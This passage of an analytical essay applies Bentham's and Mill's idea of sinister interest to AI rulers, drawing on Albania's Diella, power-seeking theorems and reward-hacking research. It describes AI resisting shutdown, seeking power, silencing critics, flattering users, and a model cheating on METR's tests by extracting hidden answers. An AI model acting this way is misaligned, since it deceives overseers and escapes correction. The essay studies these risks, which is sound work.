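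The budgets followed this pattern. Fujiwara's estimates imply that, after 1998, health care's share of spending grew by 3.9 percentage points more in a state where *S* was 1 than in a state where it was 0. After 2002, it grew by 2.9 points less. Combining the two periods, he estimates that a complete switch to machines raised the share, which averaged about 10%, by 3.4 points over eight years.

He chose health care because richer Brazilians often use private doctors, while poorer people depend on the public system. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share who had at least seven prenatal visits rose by about 7 percentage points, and the share of their babies born weighing less than 2.5 kilograms fell by about half a point. More educated mothers saw no such improvement.

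The sample is small, at twenty-seven states, and the estimate for prenatal visits is imprecise. But an unrelated event could explain the spending result only if it favoured states with many large municipalities after one election and worked against them after the next. A more serious limitation is that total state spending did not measurably rise. The money for health came largely from a category called "administration and planning". Some of that may have been waste, but Fujiwara acknowledges that the cuts could have hurt people in ways his data do not record.

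*Free or fair elections?* (2020), a later study of the same machines, reports that they stopped officials from adding votes during the count but gave people more reason to vote illegally more than once. It also found that voter registration grew faster in municipalities that used the machines, which could be a sign of ballot stuffing, and that giving poorer people an effective vote did not necessarily increase public spending. Fujiwara had found no jump in registration at the 40,500 line and little evidence of fraud. The two studies disagree more about fraud than about spending, because Fujiwara found that states had moved money to health care without a clear increase in total spending.

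In *Who Benefits from an Increase in Enfranchisement?*, Lagaras, Schneider and Tsoutsoura traced gains from the voting machines to more jobs and higher wages in the public sector. They also found that lower-skilled people became more likely to start businesses. Extra public jobs can mean more nurses and teachers, but they can also be favours to supporters, like the offices Bentham complained about.

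### Reserved seats in Indian villages

Since the mid-1990s, India has reserved a third of the positions at the head of its village councils for women, choosing the councils at random. The councils provide much of the infrastructure in rural areas, including wells and roads. In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) compared what reserved and unreserved councils had provided, using data on 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. Because the choice was random, the two groups of villages should have been alike on average before the women took office.

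Leaders of each sex invested more in the infrastructure that mattered most to their own sex. J-PAL, a research network that Duflo co-founded, reports that councils headed by women in Rajasthan invested in 2.62 more drinking-water facilities on average. They did less for roads, which were in 8% worse condition.

Women could already vote in these villages. If the vote were enough, male heads who wanted women's support should already have been building what women needed, and reserving the top job for a woman should have changed little. The result therefore goes beyond Malcolm's argument that the right to vote leads governments to treat people better, and is closer to Mill's view that rulers see other people's interests from outside.

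The study's evidence on motives supports this reading. According to J-PAL, female heads served women better because the two groups already wanted much the same things. J-PAL reports no evidence that female heads acted differently because they were inexperienced, came from poorer backgrounds or expected to lose the next election. They also paid no more attention to women's complaints than to men's.

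Random selection makes this the strongest of the four comparisons, but it doesn't show whether the villages were better off overall. People who needed the roads lost something, and a reserved seat could lead to men's interests being neglected instead.

Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020), in *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, looked for a similar pattern in 3,167 Brazilian municipalities between 2000 and 2015. Deaths among children under five declined where voters elected a female mayor, and where women's share of seats in the state legislature or the federal Chamber of Deputies reached 20%. These women were not assigned to office at random, and a town that elects its first female mayor may be changing in other ways that also help children, so this study adds only a little to the Indian study.

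### Do democracies govern differently?

Studies of whole countries are less encouraging. In 2004, Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared public policy in democracies and non-democracies, using data on 142 countries from 1960 to 1990. After allowing for factors such as income and the age of the population, they found little difference in economic and social policy. Other researchers have found the opposite, and Fujiwara cites a survey that called the evidence "both voluminous and full of contradictory results".

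These broad comparisons can miss the kind of change Fujiwara measured. Brazil counts as a democracy in both 1994 and 2002, although far more of its poorer citizens cast valid votes in 2002. But studies of single reforms may give too favourable a picture, since researchers and journals are less interested in reforms that changed nothing.

Mulligan and his colleagues did find one large difference. Non-democracies were more likely to torture and execute people, censor the press and maintain big armies. John Stuart Mill had listed unlimited power and freedom from criticism among the things rulers gain by governing badly. A ruler might spend about as much as a democracy on schools and pensions and also imprison his critics, which spending figures alone would not show.

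Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels also challenge the link between voters and governments. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they claimed that most people vote out of loyalty to a party or social group and pay little attention to policy. They also argued that voters punish governments for bad luck. Their best-known example is that shark attacks cost Woodrow Wilson votes on the New Jersey shore in 1916, but Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined a much larger set of attacks in 2018 and found little evidence that sharks affect elections. The broader claim about loyalty does not depend on this example.

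New voters can benefit even if voters are this inattentive, because politicians can respond to what they expect voters to do. The legislators in Miller's study acted as soon as women could vote, before seeing how many would turn out or whom they would support. The benefits in these studies, such as a working tap or a doctor at the clinic, were also easy to notice, so we can learn little from the results about hidden harms.

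Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in 2014 that the average American's views had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups. They compared 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 with what the government went on to do. Other political scientists replied that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about nine-tenths of the proposals, and that the rich got their way on only slightly more than half of the rest.

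Gilens and Page's data compare people who could all vote. The data suggest that an equal vote does not bring equal influence, which Bentham could have said of any country where money buys access to ministers. But even on Gilens and Page's reading, the data do not show how average citizens would have fared without a vote. Cascio and Washington's study is better evidence on that point because it follows the same counties before and after the law changed.

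### How the vote changed policy

New voters can change policy in two ways. Politicians already in office may change course to keep their seats, or the new voters may replace them with people who want different things. Fujiwara could not separate the two, because Brazil's voting machines changed whose votes counted and probably also who won, with left-wing parties gaining some ground. Miller found that legislators responded almost at once, which suggests that sitting politicians changed course, since there had been little time to replace them.

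The American and Brazilian results depend on politicians who want office and can lose it. The studies measure how these politicians respond when more people gain the power to remove them. In India, the voters stayed the same and the officeholder changed, so Chattopadhyay and Duflo measured the effect of having a leader who shares the concerns of the people she governs.

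## Can an AI ruler have an interest of its own?

Mayors, legislators and village heads all have something to gain from office. In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced a computer program called Diella as a minister and gave it responsibility for public procurement, the contracts that the state awards to private companies. Diella has the face and voice of a woman in traditional dress. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes Rama as saying, "Diella never sleeps, she doesn't need to be paid, she has no personal interests."

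If Rama was right, much of the case against unchecked rulers does not apply to machines. James Mill assumed in his deduction that governors have ordinary human appetites, and the lawyers Bentham criticized had fees to protect. An official with no appetites and no income would have neither motive.

### Diella's record

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. AKSHI, the state agency for digital services, developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it. Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption". According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the announcement, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella's main duty was to assess every bid independently and objectively.

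A year later there was still very little evidence to judge it by. The head of Albania's procurement agency told reporters in September 2026 that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. His account is hard to reconcile with what experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations said in December 2025. According to the Kosovan outlet Koha, they said Diella was already making decisions on tenders more efficient and impartial. In an undated government notice, MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement is the autumn of the following year, probably 2027.

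Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They have charged the director and deputy director, but had indicted nobody by August 2026. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, and El País reported no sign that anyone had used Diella to commit fraud.

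Albania's Constitutional Court has since ruled that Diella is not a minister in any legal sense. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament had asked it to strike down parts of the decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up a virtual minister. The court dismissed the request in October 2026, with two judges dissenting. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that Diella is a program that cannot act independently, so the rules on who may hold office and what is incompatible with holding it do not apply to it.

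Rules on incompatibility are an ordinary safeguard against sinister interests. The court set them aside without finding that Diella was free of such interests. It held that the official with the legal power remains responsible for anything done through an AI system, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). That official can have interests of their own, like anyone else.

In November 2026 the government had Diella present a new model of centralised purchasing, as Kalemi (2026) reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama announced a second program, Gjoni, at the same event. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama also said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". If people can check and overturn Diella's decisions, Diella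 is not an AI ruler, and we cannot learn from its record how one would behave. But Rama's claim that a machine has no interests would matter a great deal for a system that did rule, and whether the claim is true depends on what an interest is.

### Interests as pleasures and pains

For Bentham, interests consist of pleasures and pains, so a system that feels nothing has no interests, sinister or otherwise. On this reading, Rama's claim about Diella is correct if Diella feels nothing, which seems likely.

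Bentham's table of human motives gives some of the corresponding interests comic names. *Imagining Interest* (Engelmann, 2001) mentions the "interest of the pillow", which is the interest in avoiding work, and the "interest of the gall-bladder", which covers the pleasures and pains of disliking people. When Rama said that Diella never sleeps, he was claiming that it has no interest of the pillow. It presumably has no interest of the gall-bladder either, and so no grudges that would lead it to exclude a supplier.

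Engelmann argues that people have misread Bentham as a crude materialist. On his reading, Bentham treats interests as products of the imagination, because people act on pleasures and pains they picture in advance. A minister who takes a bribe is moved by the thought of the house he will buy with it. Bentham also wrote that conduct follows a person's interest "according to his own conception of it", even if that conception is wrong, so proof that corrupt ministers end up unhappy would not have reassured him. But what the minister pictures still has to be a pleasure or a pain. A program might accurately predict that a decision will lead to its deletion, but if it feels nothing, it cannot find that prospect painful.

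This reading gives a clear answer for a system that certainly feels nothing, but it may give none for more advanced systems, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine can feel. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, assume that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests that matter morally. By that standard, a government that wanted to put an advanced AI in charge could not simply announce that the AI had no interests.

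### Interests as settled habits

Mill meant his account of interest to help predict what rulers will do. He thought an unprejudiced observer's view of a man's interest was one of the least important considerations. To know what a man's interest is in practice, Mill wrote, "you must know the cast of his habitual feelings and thoughts". Everybody has some interests that he cares about and others that he does not. Anyone can prove to a spendthrift that he has an interest in a comfortable old age, but we can't use that proof to predict how he will spend his wages.

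We could apply this method to an AI by watching what it does. Suppose a procurement system always chooses the cheapest bid, even after cheap firms deliver late and even when its instructions mention quality. An observer could say that the system cares about low prices, in Mill's practical sense, and predict its decisions without knowing whether it feels anything. If the cheapest firms bid low by underpaying their workers, those workers would be no better off than under a minister who had taken a bribe.

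This stretches what Mill meant. He mentioned feelings as well as thoughts, and as a utilitarian he would not have said that a being without feelings has a good of its own. But his way of predicting conduct can apply to machines even if his view of happiness cannot.

A stable goal may still not amount to an interest. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees, but nobody thinks it has an interest in warmth. A badly drafted law could favour the cheapest bidder as reliably as the imaginary procurement system does. Mill's kings benefited from high taxes and silent critics, but neither the law nor the system has a self that could benefit from low prices. On this view, the system is faulty and the remedy is to correct its goal, since it has no motive to guard against.

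The objection is right that an AI ruler need not gain anything from its power, but this does less to show that the AI is safe. Mill said that people have unselfish interests as well as selfish ones, and unselfish interests can also do harm. A ruler who persecutes heretics to save their souls may gain nothing from it, but he can be as hard to restrain as one who persecutes them to take their land.

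A capable AI also differs from a badly drafted law, which stays as it is until somebody repeals it. An AI that plans can find another way to its goal when people block the first, and it may plan around people who try to correct it. Mill wanted to decide how far to trust those who hold power, and for that purpose stable goals therefore seem enough to count as an interest.

A language model, the type of system behind most recent chatbots, may not have stable goals of this kind. Its behaviour depends heavily on the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. If one user asks for the employers' case in a strike and the next asks for the strikers' case, the model will write both equally fluently. El País reports that Diella told parliament, in a video recorded beforehand, that it had no ambitions or personal interests. Whoever prepared the video could as easily have had Diella say the opposite,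 so the speech is no evidence of whether it has any.

Mill partly answers this, because he thought that human conduct also changes with circumstances. A class of men might be modest and reasonable while a stronger power stood over them, but he expected "a total change" once they became the strongest themselves. We don't conclude from such changes that human rulers have no interests. A government would also probably keep its AI's model and instructions fixed rather than change the prompt every day, and the combination might be more predictable than any human official.

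If changing a paragraph of instructions can make a model defend strikers instead of employers, its settled habits come mainly from the instructions. The model would have an apparent interest of its own only if some of its preferences stayed the same when the instructions changed, which researchers can try to measure.

If a system does what its instructions say, it may serve the interest of the people who wrote them. According to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, prosecutors suspect AKSHI officials of favouring certain companies through unlawful criteria and accuse others of frightening competitors into withdrawing their appeals. An incorruptible machine would not have prevented this. If somebody writes the criteria to fit one company, a program that applies them impartially will choose that company every time, and it cannot consider an appeal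 that nobody dares to bring. The fraud might be harder to spot, because everyone could see that the program had taken no bribe.

### Does the self-interest objection lapse?

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, considers an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, whether they decide alone or together. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by experts, do not apply to rule by such a system.

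Some objections to giving educated people extra votes might fail against AI rule. Critics often say that such plans insult citizens by ranking some below others. An AI ruler would leave all citizens equally without power, and nobody would have to take orders from a better-educated neighbour. Critics also say that educated people are richer than average and would govern in their own favour. It is less clear that AI rule escapes this self-interest objection.

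The objection does not apply to a system that feels nothing on Bentham's reading, but on Mill's it still applies unless the system's settled goals agree with the general good. We could rule out a sinister interest in a human king by defining him as perfectly wise and fair. Donahue's definition seems to do the same for an AI ruler, because a ruler with a goal other than the general good would often make incorrect decisions. Bentham's difficulty was that the people who write a constitution cannot tell in advance whether they will get such a ruler.

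People would have much the same difficulty judging an AI before it rules as they would judging a future king. They could test it on old decisions where everybody now agrees about the right answer, and it might do better than every human expert, but they would be testing it while people could still switch it off. Mill distrusted such evidence about future kings because he thought that flattery and obedience would change them. Flattery and obedience may not change an AI, but a test held before it has power cannot settle whether they would.

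AI rule might also lack a protection that human societies usually have. Mill believed that justice mostly wins in the end because selfish interests are divided. Some people benefit from what is wrong, but others benefit from what is right, and the few who care about justice for its own sake can join the second group and help it prevail. If a government ran copies of one AI in every office, the copies' interests would not be divided, because a faulty goal in the treasury's copy would also be present in those running the courts and the police.

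The self-interest objection therefore does not apply to the ideal ruler Donahue defines, but it still applies to a real system whose goals people have to judge from outside.

Donahue's own objection, which he calls the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, would apply even to the ideal ruler. He holds that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, enough opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. British campaigners, for example, spent decades persuading the public and Parliament to abolish slavery in most of the empire. If an AI ruler had decreed abolition at the start, the same law would have come sooner, but the British people would have had no part in it. They would have lost the chance to put right a national wrong together, though they could still have been kind to one another in private life.

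The same example makes the objection hard to accept, because anyone enslaved in 1790 would surely have preferred the decree. A people's moral record is worth most to those who can wait for it to improve without serious harm, and excluded people usually cannot. Donahue may still have identified a real loss, and he thinks it should guide how we use digital technology in politics however good the technology becomes. But if an AI ruler did make better decisions, this loss alone probably would not justify refusing them.

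Mill also worried about what successful despotism does to a people over time. He thought the rule of the Caesars greatly benefited the first generation to live under it, because it ended civil war and curbed the abuses of provincial governors. That generation still had the wealth and mental energy that centuries of freedom had produced, and in Mill's view Rome slowly used them up. This is too simple as history, since the empire in the west lasted about five hundred years after Augustus took power. It is still a useful warning against judging an AI ruler by its early record, because the AI might govern well for its first twenty years partly because it had inherited a population used to governing itself.

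### AI systems among the excluded

If an AI can suffer or benefit, people have obligations towards it as well as reasons to fear it. Bentham thought that what matters about an animal is whether it can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. By that standard, a machine with feelings belongs to the community, and its good is part of the universal interest.

An AI ruler's interest would be sinister only if pursuing it took more happiness from others than it gave the ruler. If a machine can feel, its interest in continuing to run is no more sinister in itself than a judge's interest in his salary. That interest would become sinister if, for example, the machine diverted electricity from hospitals to keep running.

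Bentham's test depends on how many there are on each side, as when he weighed lawyers' families against other families. It could therefore favor machines over people if machines are easy to copy, as Bradley and Saad expect. If a country had ten million people and a billion contented AI systems, the universal interest might lie mostly with the machines, and a government that ran the country for their benefit would have no sinister interest by Bentham's definition. Mill's version is safer for the people in this example, because he wanted equal justice for minorities, and even a very happy majority does not ensure that.

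For now, people hold power over AI systems. Bradley and Saad think this could lead to serious wrongs, because if AI systems merit moral consideration, aligning them with human aims could easily involve mistreating them. Their main example is an imaginary whole-brain emulation, a computer system that copies the causal structure of a human brain. In their story, a company called OpenMind builds one in the 2080s from scans of thousands of volunteers and names it Emma. Emma can think coherently only after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error. The company then secretly places Emma in virtual situations to test how safe it is, and also confines it, monitors it and changes its goals.

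Bradley and Saad list wrongful disenfranchisement among ten kinds of wrong that developers might commit in this way. Emma's case shows why somebody might make that charge. Other people make the rules about where Emma may go, what it may know and even what it may want, and Emma has no say in them. If Emma has interests, it is therefore one of the excluded in Mill's sense, and his reasons for expecting neglect apply to it. Officials who are busy with voters can put off thinking about emulations, and when they do think about them, they do so without ever having been one.

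The people who decide about Emma also have something to gain by ignoring its interests. Bradley and Saad point out that such systems would provide cheap labour, and that their creators could make large profits by selling copies. In the story, most of the public ignores or denies the possibility that emulations are conscious, and employees who raise the question tend to leave the company quietly.

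Bradley and Saad begin with emulations partly because nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests, whereas people already have such an incentive with today's kind of AI. Bentham would have called the resulting bias interest-begotten prejudice. The incentive is a reason to be cautious when a company that sells AI systems says they have no feelings, though it doesn't show that they have any.

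Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning systems that merit moral consideration, and that developers should wait until they have dealt with the ethical problems. They do not recommend building unaligned systems instead or claim that ethical alignment is impossible. Their argument applies only to systems with interests that matter morally, because denying a vote to a system without such interests does not wrong it.

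Giving such systems the vote would cause its own problems, because a company that ran a million copies of a system aligned with its aims might control a million votes. Mill was not troubled by the thought that wives would vote as their husbands told them, but a husband could gain only one extra vote that way.

Mill's plan for a society divided between labourers and employers would suit this case better than allocating votes by headcount. He wanted each class to influence about the same number of votes in Parliament, although there were far more labourers. Neither class could then get its way without winning over some fair-minded members on the other side. If AI systems turned out to have interests, this principle would support giving them some voice in government, but not letting them rule alone.

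## Would an AI ruler serve its own position or its score?

A prime minister usually wants to stay in office, and to do that he needs results that look good to voters. An AI ruler might have similar interests. It might protect its position because it could achieve very little without power. It might also pursue a good score on whatever measure people used to judge it, such as the number of complaints, even when a better score helped nobody. It would not have to feel anything to have these interests, since a settled goal counts as an interest in Mill's practical sense.

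### Power as a means to almost any end

James Mill argued that power helps a person towards any end. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument about machines in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. They held that machines with very different aims would share some instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help it achieve almost any other goal.

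Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. It can't make them if somebody destroys it, so it has a reason to protect itself. It has similar reasons to stop anybody from reprogramming it to make staples and to acquire more steel. Most of this reasoning also applies if the goal is to write poems or cure diseases. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes survival, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

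*Instrumental Convergence*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that defends the idea, compares such machines to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. On this view the danger is "not malice, but indifference". The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine tasked with proving a mathematical conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis. It might turn the whole planet, and everyone on it, into computers to help with the proof.

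### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Critics replied that people who worry about such machines are projecting human drives onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions move it among a finite number of states, each of which gives it a certain reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

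They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure how much power a state gives an agent, they average how well the agent could do from that state across many different sets of rewards. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so it can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. The second agent has more power, even though nobody has specified either agent's goal.

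The proofs work by swapping rewards between states. In a simple case, an agent is at a junction where one path leads to shutdown and the other leads to a room with two places to settle. If it cares only about its reward in the long run, it will go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among the three states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and a place in the room gets it in the other four. So under most of the goals we could give this agent, avoiding shutdown is best.

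Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result and applied one to the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man dies at once when it goes left but can reach thousands of other outcomes by going elsewhere, most sets of rewards make it best not to go left. This is true even though most of those rewards look nothing like the game's usual score.

The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In one of their examples, an agent that cared only about its next reward would be as likely to choose a path with few later options as one with many.

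The theorems also leave much unproved. They apply to optimal policies in finite models, and trained systems are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they said they did not yet formally understand when such agents would disempower others. Keeping options open can also be harmless. By the same reasoning, a robot crossing a room tends not to smash a vase immediately, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

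### From useful to likely

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. He could probably achieve more of his ends if he were a billionaire, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. To predict that a machine will seek resources, we therefore need to know what it would give up to get them. If its only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay it.

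Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires and assumes that she chooses rationally, which means she picks the option with the highest expected utility (the average of how much she would like each outcome, weighted by its probability). In a single decision between two options, Sia is just as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the options are.

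When there are more than two options, or a series of decisions, Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, that preserve her present desires, and that give her more choices later. These biases can be slight. In one example with three options, the one that leaves least to chance is the best choice about 38% of the time, compared with 33% without any bias.

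Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Survival can even conflict with the bias against leaving things to chance, because a new and disruptive agent may make the future harder to predict by surviving. He concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow said that the assumption to question was how he spread probabilities over Sia's desires. He assumes that we can't infer anything about how much she would like one possible world from how much she likes another. Most goals we can think of are more orderly. A machine that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like a world with a million and one, and a machine with orderly goals may have much more use for steel. But this objection requires an assumption about what the machine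 wants.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the way Turner and colleagues count goals. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, and can only count sheep in various ways. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is best for most goals, so we could make dangerous machines safe by giving them the option to enter it. If that seems absurd, it is presumably because a clever agent would regard all these states as much the same. But then we can learn little about what such an agent will do by counting the states on each side, and that also applies to the original argument about shutdown.

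Thorstad also doubts that swapping rewards shows which goals an agent could easily have had. In his example, he gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who would rather rob her than help her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. His upbringing did not assign his values by shuffling them, and training does not assign an AI's goals that way either. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this point by noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

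These objections are stronger against the claim that an AI would seize power than against the claim that it would keep power it already had. Gallow's would-be billionaire has to spend years earning his fortune, but an AI ruler would already hold office and might need to do very little to keep it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict what agents do when they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI ruler is closer to having that chance than a chatbot is.

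Gallow's second bias also gives some reason to expect an AI ruler to resist correction, because correcting it may mean changing its goals, but it does not give reason to expect strong resistance. In laboratory tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to switch them off or replace them, but researchers disagree about whether this shows a motive to survive or confusion about which instructions to follow.

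### How well does Mill's list fit?

Mill's list of what kings gain by misrule begins with heavy taxes. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a desire for resources, but neither Turner and colleagues' proofs nor Gallow's results show that an AI would have one. A king can always spend more on palaces and supporters, whereas an AI ruler whose only goal was clean water might have no use for more revenue once it had built enough treatment works.

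Kings also gain by having unlimited power and making everyone conform to their preferences, and they have persecuted people for how they dressed and prayed. An AI ruler would have a reason to control whatever affected its goal, and it might prefer predictable subjects if it wanted to leave little to chance. But it would have no reason to care about people's dress or prayer unless these affected its goal.

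An AI ruler's interests would match a king's most closely when it came to silencing critics. If critics might persuade people to shut the AI down, it would have the same reason as a king to silence them. A king may also punish a joke because it hurts his pride. An AI without pride could tolerate mockery for years and act only against critics who had a real chance of success, so its subjects might think they were freer than they were.

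The comparison between human and AI rulers is weakest for privileges that bring in no money and only raise their holders above other people. A title would be useless to an AI unless it made people more obedient.

Mill's last item is the interest in keeping a discontented people ignorant, divided and poor. Any ruler that expects resistance may have this interest, whether or not it is human. Keeping people poor normally reduces a king's income, because he lives on their taxes. A ruler that could run the economy with machines would lose less. Bentham's mail-coach contractor fed his horses while they could work, but a ruler that didn't need human labour wouldn't have that reason to look after people.

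Mill's kings are also short-sighted, whereas the agents that avoid shutdown in the theorems are far-sighted. A far-sighted ruler might govern well while people could easily remove it, since misrule would put its position at risk. It might then not show the greed and impatience that Mill expected from people in power, even if its goal conflicted with the general good.

### Judges who lived on fees

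Bentham thought English judges gained by doing their job badly, because part of their income came from fees that people paid when they went to court. His complaint had little to do with how judges kept their positions. Schofield describes how Bentham attacked the fees in *Truth versus Ashhurst*, written in 1792. Judges set the fees they received. They also controlled appointments to other posts that carried fees, and those posts became more valuable as the fees rose.

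In *Scotch Reform*, Bentham wrote that a court ought to reach the decision the law requires with as little delay, expense and trouble for the parties as possible, but that judges wanted as much profit as they could get with as little effort. They collected fees at particular steps in a case, so they invented more steps. This made the procedure so complicated that ordinary people had to hire lawyers, who also profited from the complications.

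Some litigants gained too. A man who knew he owed money could use the delay to avoid paying, and a man with an unjust claim could use the expense to wear down his opponent. Bentham thought dishonest lawsuits were more profitable to judges than honest ones, and so gave judges an interest in encouraging dishonesty.

Suppose a judge earns £1 for each hearing, and a case needs two hearings. If he holds ten, he earns £10 instead of £2, although the parties gain nothing from the extra eight. Bentham claimed that for every shilling a lawyer kept, he had to take a pound, or twenty shillings, from his client, because he received only a share of the fees. At that rate, the judge's extra £8 would cost the parties £160. His verdict might still be correct, so anyone who checked only his verdicts would find nothing wrong.

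The judge in this example doesn't want the parties to suffer. In manuscripts for *Scotch Reform*, Bentham observed that lawyers don't profit directly from their clients' distress, just as a butcher doesn't enjoy the agonies of a dying lamb. But the steps that cause the distress also earn the fees, so a client can hope at best for a lawyer who is indifferent to his troubles. People who worry about superintelligent machines expect much the same indifference from them.

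Bentham thought fees would be a perfectly good way to pay lawyers who had no power over how often fees fell due or how much work each one covered. Judges did have that power, so he proposed to pay them salaries. A salary would stop a judge from profiting from extra hearings, but he might then be tempted to avoid work by holding one hearing in a case that needed two.

### High scores without the work

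Engineers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning, which works rather like paying fees. The system tries different actions and receives a score for the results, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high score without doing what the score's designers wanted.

Thorstad describes some simple cases. One agent's score depended on how few unwatered tomato plants were visible, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but was scored on how high the top of the red block was when it let go. It learned to stand the red block on end and let it fall. An AI ruler whose score depended on how few complaints it received could similarly make it harder to complain.

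More advanced systems also exploit their tests. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

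METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also added code to its early submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

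| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, the usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the estimates robust, and it judged from other evidence that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems. The 270-hour figure is therefore probably due more to cheating than to skill. METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might find a different rate.

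OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report because it drew on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI did give METR access to the model's reasoning and told it about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company. Still, a developer can gain from a high score even if its model has no interests of its own, so Bentham would have wanted to know who counted the cheating and who benefited from the result.

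Approval can also serve as a score. Researchers have found that chatbots often agree with users who are wrong and praise work that does not deserve it. A likely reason is that training rewards the answers people rate highly, and people tend to like being told they are right.

Mill worried that flatterers would corrupt a king, but an AI ruler that depended on approval ratings might flatter its subjects. Mill complained that able men had found arguments for refusing to pay the national debt and for taxing only savings, and he expected a ruling majority to find such arguments persuasive when they suited its interest. An AI could tailor such arguments to each citizen, which might raise its ratings. Ratings measure people's apparent interest, so a ruler could raise its ratings by changing what people believed without changing their lives.

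### Does the system want the score?

Bentham's judge holds extra hearings because he wants the money, whereas a trained system may only have learned to do what scored well in training.

Thorstad discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to collect keys, and where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. An agent pursuing a high score would have opened the chests. This one kept a habit that had been useful in training but no longer was.

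The difference affects which remedy would work. If Parliament replaces fees with a salary, a judge who was padding his cases for money has no reason to continue. Abolishing a score does not remove a habit that a system has already learned from it, so engineers might have to retrain the system. But the judge will look for other ways to get money, whereas a system with a narrow habit may do nothing new when people block that habit.

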